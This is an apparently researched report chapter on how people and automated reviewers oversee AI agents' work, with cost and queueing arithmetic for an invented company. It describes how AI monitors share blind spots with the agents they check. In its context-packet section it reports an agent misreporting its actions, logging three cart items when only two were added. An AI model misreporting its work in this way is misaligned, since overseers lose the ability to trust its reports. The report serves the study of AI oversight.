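Projects that merge many changes dominate the first column. The second column averages the projects' review rates, giving more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The gap of almost eight percentage points disappears in the second column, so it probably comes from projects that merge many AI-written changes but have relatively few regular contributors. The first column is the better guide to how much AI-written code escapes human review, and the second to what the typical contributor's project does.

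Both comparisons could miss a difference, because the researchers could detect AI use only when it left traces, such as a marker added by a coding tool. They found traces in about 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, and many of the changes they counted as human-written must also contain AI-written code.

But reviewers left far fewer comments per line. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a sign of reduced attention. Some of the drop may have another cause, since the line counts include software-generated files, which nobody would normally comment on. But a stable coverage rate doesn't show that reviewers look as closely as they used to.

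Coverage was far lower for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. The rate fell partly because new projects with little review entered the data. Among projects active throughout, it was still 44% in June 2026. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote the changes.

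In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in popular open-source projects. No other person reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged changes that someone made with an AI agent, compared with 19.8% of those that people made alone. Most of these AI-assisted changes came from contributors who had not written any of the project's existing code, whom one would expect maintainers to check most carefully. The changes may have been small and easy, but the researchers didn't examine why they received so little review.

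Automated reviewers had not replaced the missing human reviewers in those projects. Merged AI-assisted changes from new contributors averaged 0.05 pieces of automated feedback each, so most had neither kind of review. An organisation that finds low human coverage in its own records should check whether software reviewed the remaining items rather than assume it did.

### How selection changes the number of faults caught

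None of these four studies measured how many faults automated reviewers catch. That number matters most when software selects what people see.

Of the invented company's 240 items a day, 12 are faulty. People who review every item catch 70% of the faulty ones, or 8.4 a day. If the company adds an automated reviewer that flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, it flags 9.6 of the 12 faulty items and 22.8 of the 228 sound ones. If people review only the flagged items, they see about 32 a day and, at the same 70% catch rate, find 6.7 faults.

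The company has cut first-line work from 64 hours a day to under 9, but it misses 1.7 more faults each day. To find as many as before, reviewers would have to catch 8.4 of the 9.6 flagged faults, or 87.5%. They might manage this with the 55 hours a day they have to spare, since they could spend an hour on each flagged item and still do only half as much work as before. But about 70% of the flags are false alarms, and reviewers who dismiss false alarms all day may start to dismiss real faults too. The company would have to measure the catch rate under the new process instead of assuming it.

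People can catch only the faulty items that the software flags. If it flagged less than 70% of them, people would catch fewer faults than before, even if they never made a mistake.

The figure of 6.7 also assumes that the flagged faults are no easier for people to spot than the others. If the software flags every fault people would have caught, they will still catch all 8.4. If people are especially good at finding the faults the software misses, they will catch only 6.0. Before introducing selection, the company could have people and software review the same few hundred items separately and see which faults each finds.

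The money at stake depends on which faults get through. With the losses assumed earlier ($5,000 for a faulty supplier payment, $600 for a larger refund and $40 for a small one), reviewing only flagged items would save about $3,300 a day in reviewers' time and cost about $3,400 in additional losses. If people also reviewed every supplier payment, whether or not the software had flagged it, the result would be much better:

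| Process | Items people review | First-line hours | Faults caught | Loss avoided a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 240 | 64 | 8.4 | $17,000 |
| People review flagged items | 32 | 9 | 6.7 | $13,600 |
| People review flagged items and all supplier payments | 66 | 17 | 7.3 | $16,400 |

The last option takes about a quarter of the original hours and prevents 96% of the loss that full review would prevent. It catches fewer faults than full review, but most of the additional faults it misses are in refunds.

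The same software would catch more faults if it only commented and people continued to review everything. A fault would then get through only if both the software and the reviewer missed it. If their mistakes were unrelated and reviewers accepted every correct flag, together they would catch 94% of faults, or 11.3 a day. When the software selects what people review, both must catch the fault, so the combined catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Adding the software as a second check therefore suits a company that wants to catch more faults, while using it to select suits one that wants to save time.

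Software could also block every flagged item without human review. It would stop 9.6 faults a day, more than people catch when they review everything, but it would also block almost 23 sound payments and refunds. People checking the flagged items can release the sound ones, but they also let through 2.9 of the faults the software had found.

### When AI checks work that AI wrote

The 80% flag rate may not apply to the company's own agents. If the automated reviewer uses the same model as the agent, or a similar one, it may make the same mistakes. For example, if both think a refund deadline is later than it is, the agent may propose a refund that is too late, and the reviewer will not flag it.

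Different models can also make the same mistake if they use the same information. In the invented example of the 1,900 euro refund, the customer had already got the money back through the card company. An automated reviewer with access only to the order, the letters and the refund policy would have approved the refund too, however good its model was.

An agent's own checks can make a reviewer built on the same model less useful. Agents often test and correct their work before submitting it, which removes the faults they can recognise. The remaining faults are more likely to be ones the model doesn't recognise, so the reviewer is left mostly with the cases it is worst at.

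Even a small shared blind spot can matter. Suppose the agent and the automated reviewer both miss the same 3 of the 12 daily faults. The software flags 80% of the other nine, or 7.2. People then catch 5.0 faults a day, compared with 6.7 if there were no shared blind spot. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 7.2, fewer than the 8.4 that ordinary reviewers find when they see everything. If the blind spot covered just 1.5 faults a day, people would have to catch every flagged fault to match that 8.4.

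The overlap does much less harm when software only comments. People still see the three faults that the software can't recognise and catch 70% of them, so the daily total falls from 11.3 to about 10.6. A company that doesn't know how far the errors of its agents and its automated reviewer overlap therefore has a strong reason to keep people reviewing the items where a fault would be expensive.

There is little field evidence on how often a reviewing AI misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, and their own data don't include a count of these shared misses. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues found that several AI reviewers, or repeated runs of the same one, sometimes raised the same issues. This evidence is anecdotal, and reviewers would also agree if they were all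 correct. Still, it is a reason not to treat several automated approvals as independent checks.

Some teams in those interviews give the same project instructions to the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it, which could increase the overlap. Sharing instructions helps both follow the team's conventions, but if the instructions contain a mistake, the coding AI will follow it and the reviewing AI will confirm that the code matches the instructions.

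Using a model from another developer may reduce shared errors, though models trained on much the same text can still share some. Giving the reviewer a different source of evidence is probably more dependable. In the refund case, a fixed rule that searched the card company's records for an earlier repayment would have caught the fault with no understanding of the case. Such a rule catches only the fault it was written for, so it works best alongside a broader check.

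To estimate the overlap, the company needs real faults by its own agents that people or later events revealed. It can rerun the automated reviewer on those items, with the later corrections removed, and count how many it flags. Faults that an employee invents for a test may be easier to recognise. If the reviewer flags 80% of the invented faults but only half of the real ones, the company should use the lower figure to decide how many items people can safely skip.

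## Gathering the context a reviewer needs

People also miss faults when they lack the right records. The specialist who approved the 1,900 euro refund never saw the card company's records, though he spent most of ten minutes looking things up. First-line reviewers in the invented company spend 9 of their 16 minutes per item this way. If the right evidence arrived with each item, they would save much of that time and might also catch more faults.

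### What a reviewer has to know

To judge an agent's action, a reviewer needs the request in its original words. An agent can misunderstand a request and carry out the wrong task perfectly, and its own restatement of the request would hide the mistake. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent was permitted to do and who it was acting for.

A reviewer needs a record of what the agent did and saw, because a decision that looks sensible may be based on an outdated price list. The reviewer also needs to know what will change, including later effects such as an automatic payment. How sure the reviewer should be before approving the change depends on whether the company can undo it, and until when. Earlier decisions on similar cases show what is normal and help reviewers treat customers consistently.

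The agent's account can't replace this evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

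### Measuring the search

If reviewers read records in software that logs each page they open, the company can estimate search time from the log. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026) did this with 29 physicians in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, measuring the time between one page opening and the next. They note that such a log doesn't show whether somebody was reading, writing or thinking.

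The time an item stays open is a poor measure of the effort it takes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the cost of AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. It found no standard way to measure the effort each task takes, because most industry figures record elapsed time, so its model uses estimates from practitioners.

Reviewers who send an item back should record what information was missing, if any. If one in ten reviews at the invented company ended with an item sent back for missing information, after 11 minutes of searching and recording, the team would spend 4.4 hours a day on reviews that produced no decision. The team could also tally the missing records to decide which one to attach first. But the count will be too low if reviewers approve items despite not finding something they need, so the form should also let them report missing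 information when they approve.

### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work at least once a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers worked for Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects.

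The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- Before giving an agent a task, they set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- They worked out a plan with the agent and divided the task into small pieces.
- They watched the agent work and stopped it if necessary. Few did this often, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly.
- They reviewed the finished work, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

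Two of these happen before there is anything to review, so a company that times only its reviews will underestimate how long oversight takes. The early work also gives people context. A developer who helped write the plan knows what the agent was supposed to do and doesn't have to work it out from the finished code. One participant spent a long time on a font-size change because the agent had written the code. Others felt they had to reread everything after each correction, since the agent might have altered something else.

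To keep up, the developers used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skimming the output and the agent's explanations | The fault is small or looks normal |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent is wrong and the reviewer can't tell |

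Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are reasonable. Reading good test results may well find more faults than reading thousands of lines of code. But interviews can't show how often developers use each shortcut or how many faults get through, and the 17 people interviewed were heavy users at well-resourced firms, who aren't typical. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer ones are probably harder to review.

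In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work could contain a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. Reviewers may therefore need someone to tell them which evidence would reveal a fault, because they can run many checks without ever looking at it.

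### Search time in hospitals and security centres

The best measurements of search time come from medicine. Two researchers at Cerner (Medical Xpress, 2020), a maker of health record systems, analysed 2018 data on about 100 million patient visits to some 155,000 US physicians. Physicians spent an average of 16 minutes and 14 seconds per visit in the electronic record. They spent a third of that time, 5 minutes and 22 seconds, on chart review, which means reading what the record already contains (Healio, *Physicians spend 16 minutes using EHR for each patient encounter*, 2020).

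Complicated cases take much longer. Emén and colleagues gave physicians the records of three patients, which ran to between 997 and 3,050 pages each. Although a doctor had summarised the records in advance, the physicians still opened an average of 8.3 original notes per patient, so people evidently want to look at the originals even when they have a careful summary. They took an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds per patient, which included writing a summary and a care plan.

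Security analysts have a similar job. They need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. Analysts there spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting for results, and only a small part of it making judgements. The researchers observed this but did not time it. Still, it suggests that the invented company's 9 minutes out of 16 is plausible. A company whose reviewers spend only a third of their time searching, like the physicians, has less to gain.

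### Tools that collect the evidence

Banstola and colleagues built an AI tool that searches the same systems the analysts search and drafts a report. The tool can read records but not change them, and an analyst still decides each case. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 cases between late April and July 2026.

The analysts used the tool on only three cases in the first month. It presented its search results as text, and an analyst couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each original page, and the analysts began using it regularly. Other improvements and growing familiarity may have contributed, but the analysts had good reason to hold back at first.

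The analysts accepted the tool's evidence more readily than its judgement. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Some of the difference came from local knowledge. Of 40 alerts that the tool marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those were about a kind of network tunnel. Students at the university often set up such tunnels, but no system the tool could search recorded this.

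The researchers estimate that the tool saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per case, after estimating about 15 minutes without the tool. But the third took 20.6 minutes, which is within the 20 to 30 minutes that analyst had estimated for complex cases and much longer than the 8 minutes for routine ones. Nobody timed the manual work, the analysts chose which cases to give the tool, and nobody independently checked their decisions. The recorded times included interruptions, though, so the real times were probably shorter.

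Relying on users' impressions of time saved is risky. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer questions about heart-failure patients with and without an AI summary. The physicians took 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and were about equally accurate. Yet seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time. The study was too small to rule out a modest saving.

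Helping people decide where to look may work better than summarising everything. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes software that learned which evidence analysts had used in past investigations, then suggested what to check for a new alert. In a test with 13 non-experts, the software improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. Experienced analysts might gain less because they already know where to look.

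### A context packet, field by field

Suppose an agent at the invented company receives an email asking it to send a customer's refunds to a new bank account. It proposes to change the customer's record and summarises the case like this: the customer has new bank details, and the order number confirms who they are. A busy reviewer could approve that in seconds. A good context packet would contain the following:

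| Field | What the packet contains | Link to raw evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Replace the bank account for refunds | The original email, with the sender's full address |
| Permission | The agent may propose the change, but policy requires a phone call to the customer first | The agent's permissions and the policy |
| What the agent did and saw | It matched the name and order number but did not compare email addresses | The log of its searches and the records they returned |
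| What will change | The account ending in 4417 becomes 9032, and a waiting refund of $640 goes to the new account | The record before and after, and the list of waiting refunds |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore the old account number, but they may be unable to recover the refund after 16:00 | The payment schedule |
| Similar cases | Reviewers refused 3 of the last 20 such requests, 2 of them because of a false address | All 20 decisions, with reasons |
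| Not found | No phone call to the customer about the change | The search of the call log and its empty result |

The reviewer can now see that nobody has phoned the customer. When she opens the email, she notices that the sender's address differs by one letter from the address in the record. She refuses the change and asks a colleague to phone the customer on the old number.

The last field is easy to forget, because a log of what an agent did normally leaves out what it failed to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend telling reviewers about the agent's unsuccessful searches, the sources it never consulted and the assumptions it made. In this example, the agent assumed that anyone who knew the order number was the customer.

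Fixed software should collect as much of the packet as possible directly from the company's systems, because an agent that writes the packet may leave out whatever it overlooked when it made the proposal. The packet can include the agent's explanation, but should label it as the agent's and keep it separate from the records.

The field for similar cases will sometimes be empty. *SherAgent* describes a sample of 596 alerts, over half of which were of a kind that had not occurred before. An empty field is useful because the reviewer then knows to take more care. Where there are earlier cases, the packet should include refusals as well as approvals, or every request will look routine.

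### What packets save and what a bad packet costs

If such packets cut context gathering in the invented company from 9 minutes to 3, handling time falls from 16 minutes to 10. The 240 items then need 40 hours of first-line work a day instead of 64, and utilisation drops from 0.89 to 0.56 with the same staff. The Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about 12 seconds with nine reviewers on duty, down from 10.5 minutes.

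To reach the same utilisation by hiring, the company would need about 115 hours of reviewing a day (64/0.56), or 19 reviewers at six hours each. That is about seven more than it has, and allowing for holidays and illness, it would have to fill more than eight full-time posts. The packets save 24 hours of reviewing a day, worth $1,440 at $60 an hour, before the cost of building and maintaining them. The specialists benefit only if the packet stays with an escalated item, since context is easily lost when a case passes between people.

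Now suppose one packet in twenty omits a fact that would change the decision. Reviewers then judge 12 items a day on incomplete evidence, without knowing which ones. They may refuse a legitimate refund or approve a fraudulent one.

If the omissions are unrelated to the faults, they affect one in twenty of the 12 faulty items, or 0.6 a day. Reviewers who catch 70% of faults would have caught 0.42 of those. With the losses assumed earlier, catching a fault saves about $2,000 on average, so the bad packets cost the company about $850 a day, which still leaves it with a net gain.

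But the omissions may well occur mostly in faulty items. If the agent didn't check the card company's records and the packet includes only what the agent checked, the missing records both cause the fault and keep the reviewer from seeing it. At worst, the 12 incomplete packets belong to the 12 faulty items and reviewers catch none of them. The saving in reviewers' time disappears once packets omit the decisive fact in about one faulty item a day. The company should therefore check whether the packets for faults it discovered later contained the evidence, because the omission rate for all items could look harmless even if most omissions were in faulty ones.

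*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, which found six omissions and one invention. Doctors who wrote notes for the same patients by hand left out the same facts in 21 of 36 cases, so most of the omissions were probably not decisive. The invention was more worrying, because the draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. All but the least experienced of six doctors removed it.

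Reviewers could use one of the six minutes saved to open the original record most likely to reveal a fault. Utilisation would then be 0.61, which is still low.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

A packet could also include an AI system's explanation of the case and its verdict. Experiments suggest that this often makes people agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had little confidence, since a company would want to send those to people. Participants without help judged 69.3% of them correctly. Those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from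 its sources judged 73.3% correctly, and no other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

Two other experiments had more mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw two candidate answers from an AI model for each question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with an AI model's answer and sometimes its explanation.

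| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | More accurate than without help | No significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two AI assessments with opposite verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change |
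| Two candidate answers (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | 17.4 points more accurate | No significant change |
| An answer with an explanation (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) | 89.2% agreed, against 62.5% with the answer alone | 47.5% avoided the error, against 27.5% with the answer alone |

The LSAT result is an exception, since the explanations helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Explanations may have worked there because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. That is a reason to doubt that they would work as well for a refund, where the decisive fact may be in another system.

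Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared evidence with explanations more directly. Participants checked facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They knew that some might be wrong, and about 30% were. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI explanation. People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article, with similar accuracy. People with the explanation were also faster, but they accepted more wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the full article may still be best for complex questions.

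The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the AI model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An assistant that looked for errors might have done better. But an agent that explains its own proposal to a reviewer is also justifying an answer it has already chosen, so the test is quite close to what many companies do.

Changing the length of an explanation is unlikely to help much. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people's accuracy depended on whether the explanation was correct, and length alone made no reliable difference.

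Showing reviewers arguments on both sides might help, but the evidence conflicts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that only this kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no benefit from showing two opposing assessments. The results may differ because participants in the Google DeepMind study could search the web, while those in the Palod study had no way to check the answer. Opposing arguments may add little when people can look at the evidence themselves.

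Good presentation doesn't guarantee better judgement. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy.

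The right kind of help can also change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round at Google DeepMind, unassisted participants judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. On the difficult sentences, the search results and quotations no longer detectably helped, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A company that tests its packets on new reviewers should test them again a few months later.

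### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

If the company does want reviewers to see an AI verdict, it can hide the verdict until they have read the evidence and recorded a provisional decision to approve or refuse. They then see the AI's recommendation and make a final decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists this sort of method, known as cognitive forcing, among the ways to make people consider the evidence for themselves. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a decision before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. They didn't test the method in their own experiments, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the harm they found from showing a verdict.

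The extra step takes time, so it makes most sense for items where a fault would do the most harm. If it added a minute to each of the invented company's 40 daily supplier payments, it would take 40 minutes a day. The company would also learn how often the AI's verdict changes a reviewer's mind, and could later check whether those changes were improvements.

Reviewers in a hurry may enter any decision just to make the verdict appear. If most provisional decisions are approvals made within a few seconds of opening the item, they have probably stopped reading the evidence before deciding.

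## Dividing review between people and passing cases on

A company without good context packets could have one employee collect the records and another judge the case. The second employee would save time, but the first would have to pass on every case, which can cause long delays, as the refund that took four hours shows.

### Jobs as groups of consecutive steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and a job as a run of consecutive steps that one person performs. First-line review in the invented company has three steps: gathering context, judging the item and recording the decision. The company now gives all three to one person, but it could split them into separate jobs after the first step, the second or both.

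In their economic model, each step requires some skill and some time, and a worker's hourly wage is the sum of the skills the job needs. The labour cost of a job, per unit of output, is

cost = total skill × (total working time + handoff time)

where handoff time is the time a worker spends passing the work to the next person. The last person in the sequence has none.

Skill and time multiply in the cost of a job because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills during every minute of it. The researchers' example is a professor who wipes the board. Her pay reflects her research and teaching, so the minutes she spends wiping are expensive. But handing the task to a cheaper worker would cost more than it saved, because somebody would have to find that worker in the middle of the lecture and explain what to do.

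The effort a handoff takes also depends on where the firm divides the work. A finished design or signed specification needs little explanation, but someone who takes over halfway through a step has to reconstruct what the previous person knew.

### Three tasks with and without handoff costs

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the choice with three tasks:

| Task | Skill | Time | Handoff time if a job ends here |
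|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If handoffs took no time, three separate workers would cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 9. One worker doing the first two tasks would need a skill of 4 for 3 units of time, which costs 12, and the third task would add 4, for a total of 16.

With handoffs included, three separate workers cost 18.5 in total. The first spends one unit of time working and three passing the work on, which costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The second costs 1 × 2.5 = 2.5, and the third costs 4. Combining the first two tasks into one job removes the long handoff. That job costs 4 × (3 + 0.5) = 14, and adding the third worker's 4 brings the total to 18.

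| Division of the work | Cost without handoffs | Cost with handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate workers | 9 | 18.5 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

The best division changes because handing off work takes longer after task 1 than after task 2. But the margin is narrow enough that if the first handoff took 2.8 units of time instead of 3, three separate workers would again be cheapest, at 17.9. A company therefore has to time its handoffs to know which division costs less.

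For review work, the model probably overstates the cost of giving one person several steps, because it adds skills together as if they never overlapped, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. Someone who can judge a refund can usually also find the order, so the invented company pays no extra wage for the combination. But the model understates some handoff costs. It leaves out the time a case waits in the next queue, and it values the handoff at the sender's wage, although in the refund case most of the repeated work fell to the specialist, who is presumably paid more.

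### How AI changes the best division

The model also covers what the researchers call a chain, in which AI performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the last output. If the output fails the check, the AI tries again and the person checks again. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and the AI gets each of two steps right 90% of the time. Checking after each step takes 2 × 5/0.9, or 11.1 minutes on average. Checking only at the end takes 5/(0.9 × 0.9), or 6.2 minutes. If the AI got each step right only half the time, both methods would take 20 minutes, and if the AI were less accurate than that, checking each step would be quicker.

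This is a reason to remove intermediate reviews as agents improve, but it assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt and that checking the end result takes no longer when the AI has done more of the work. Neither assumption is safe for payments. An agent that reads the wrong exchange rate in its first step can still produce a payment request that looks normal.

AI could make people's jobs broader or narrower. It reduces the skill and time that some tasks need, so one person can more easily do several of them. But it may also make handoffs easier, for example by summarising what has happened so far, which makes splitting the work more attractive. Demirer and colleagues leave open which effect is larger. Their data on more than 850 occupations support the prediction that steps performed by AI tend to be next to each other. They did not test their predictions about how jobs are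 divided, because firms have not had enough time to reorganise.

### What a handoff costs and what it can add

The 1,900 euro refund waited three hours in a second queue, and the specialist then searched for records that the first-line reviewer had already found. If she had also noticed that the customer's letters contradicted each other, he would not have learned this from her one-line note.

Responsibility also becomes less clear. She may have skipped the card company's records because she expected the specialist to check them, while he may have assumed that she had already checked them. Neither of them did, and the company paid the customer twice.

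Some handoffs are still worth having because they save specialists' limited time. If the two specialists reviewed all 240 items, at 16 minutes each, they would need 64 hours a day, but they have only 12. The first-line team decides 85% of the items without them.

A second reviewer can also catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can stop an item, together they catch 91%. But if each relaxes because the other will also look, and their individual catch rates fall to 45%, together they catch only about 70%, the same as one reviewer did alone.

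The purpose of the handoff determines what the second person should see. A specialist who receives a case because only specialists can grant exceptions should get the first reviewer's notes and opinion. A second reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes should get the evidence and decide before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

### Splitting first-line review in two

Suppose the invented company divides its first-line team into people who gather context and people who judge. Gathering still takes 9 minutes. The judge needs 2 minutes to read what the gatherer found, 5 to decide and 2 to record the decision, so handling time rises from 16 minutes to 18.

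With 30 items arriving an hour, the load becomes 30 × 18/60 = 9, which equals the number of people on duty. The two minutes of rereading leave no spare capacity, so the queue cannot stabilise.

A tenth person on duty would stop the queue from growing without limit, but waits would still be long. With five gatherers and five judges, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of almost 14 minutes at each step, or about 27 in total. If each of the ten people did whole reviews instead, the average wait would be only 3.3 minutes. Rereading accounts for about 9 minutes of the difference, and the other 15 come from having two groups, because a gatherer with nothing to do can't help a judge who is behind.

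The split could be worthwhile if gatherers became much faster with practice, but the gain would be small. If they cut their search time from 9 minutes to 5, items would wait about 9.5 minutes in total with three gatherers and six judges, compared with 10.5 before the split.

Lower wages are a more promising reason to split the work. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour handles an item alone for $16. After the split, the judge's 9 minutes cost $9, so the company saves money if gathering costs less than $7 an item, or about $47 an hour. At $30 an hour for the gatherer, the company would save $2.50 an item, or $600 a day.

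Gatherers may also be easier to hire. Nine qualified reviewers who do everything themselves can finish 33.75 items an hour. If they only judged, they could finish 60, though the company would need nine gatherers to keep them supplied. Splitting the work makes sense for a company that can recruit people who know how to search its records but can't find enough people with the judgement to approve payments.

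Gathering can also take place while an item is waiting anyway. Emergency departments do something similar when a triage nurse, who assesses patients on arrival, orders tests before a doctor sees them. Samiedaluie, Tilson and Ingolfsson (2022), in *Models of the Impact of Triage Nurse Standing Orders on Emergency Department Length of Stay*, point out that hospitals' instructions usually specify which patients this applies to, but not how busy the department should be for it to help. The invented company would likewise have to decide how long the queue should be before gathering early is worthwhile. Gathering early shortens the final review when the queue is long, but wastes some effort if the judge could have decided from the request alone.

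### I-PASS and structured handoffs

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on handoffs, because patients often stay longer than a doctor's shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) measured errors in nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a programme called I-PASS. It taught residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to cover the same points in every spoken and written handoff. It also included communication training, a training and observation programme for teaching staff, and a campaign to keep people using the method.

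The study covered 10,740 admissions. MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* adds that the hospitals trained children's doctors in the United States and Canada, and the programme ran from 2011 to 2013.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable cases of harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable cases of harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
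| Length of a spoken handoff, per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

As The Hospitalist (2015) notes, a before-and-after comparison can't establish that the programme caused the improvement. The hospitals may have become safer for other reasons. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the patients in the second period were healthier. Even if the programme was responsible, the study can't separate the effect of the fixed format from that of the training and observation.

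The result is still encouraging for review teams, because the residents passed on more of the important information without taking noticeably longer. But the residents could talk to each other, while a specialist who opens an escalation three hours later may have nobody to ask.

### Why theory favours a shared queue

The company has to decide whether the people or groups that receive cases should share a queue or each have their own. Queueing theory strongly supports sharing when the people are equally able to do the work. *Incentivizing Resource Pooling* explains that sharing helps because work moves from busy people to idle ones.

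The nine first-line reviewers on duty in the invented company share one queue, and the formula gives an average wait of 10.5 minutes. If each had a separate queue with a ninth of the items, the average wait would be 128 minutes. Utilisation would still be 0.89, but one reviewer could be idle while five items waited for another.

Sharing a queue helps less if some items take much longer to review than others. A refund that takes five minutes may get stuck behind several supplier disputes that take an hour each, so a separate queue for short items can reduce the average wait. The calculation also assumes that people work at the same speed in both arrangements, which was not true in one hospital.

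### An emergency department that gave up its shared queue

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) examines about 231,000 visits to the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California. Until August 2008, patients in the main area waited in a shared queue. When a bed became free, a nurse moved the next patient into it and assigned a doctor. After that, the nurse assigned a doctor as soon as the patient had been assessed. Doctors could see on a screen which waiting patients were theirs, and each doctor had a set of beds and two nurses.

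*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used difference-in-differences to compare the main area with a section for less serious cases, where the system stayed the same. In the published version, individual queues were associated with a 17% shorter stay (39 minutes for an average patient of medium severity) and a 9% shorter wait (4 minutes). The working paper had estimated a 10% shorter stay, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis.

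Doctors who knew which patients were theirs apparently did more to speed up their care. INSEAD Knowledge reports that they felt responsible for patients still in the waiting room, before meeting them. They also had more control over the beds and could ask their own nurses to speed up a test. The researchers checked whether worse care explained the time saved and ruled it out.

The hospital changed the beds and nursing arrangements at the same time as the queues, so the study does not isolate the effect of the queues. The hospital's shared queue was also less efficient than the theoretical one, which gets most of its advantage from giving the next patient to whichever doctor is free. To stop doctors from picking easy patients, the nurse instead assigned patients to doctors in a fixed order, however busy each doctor was.

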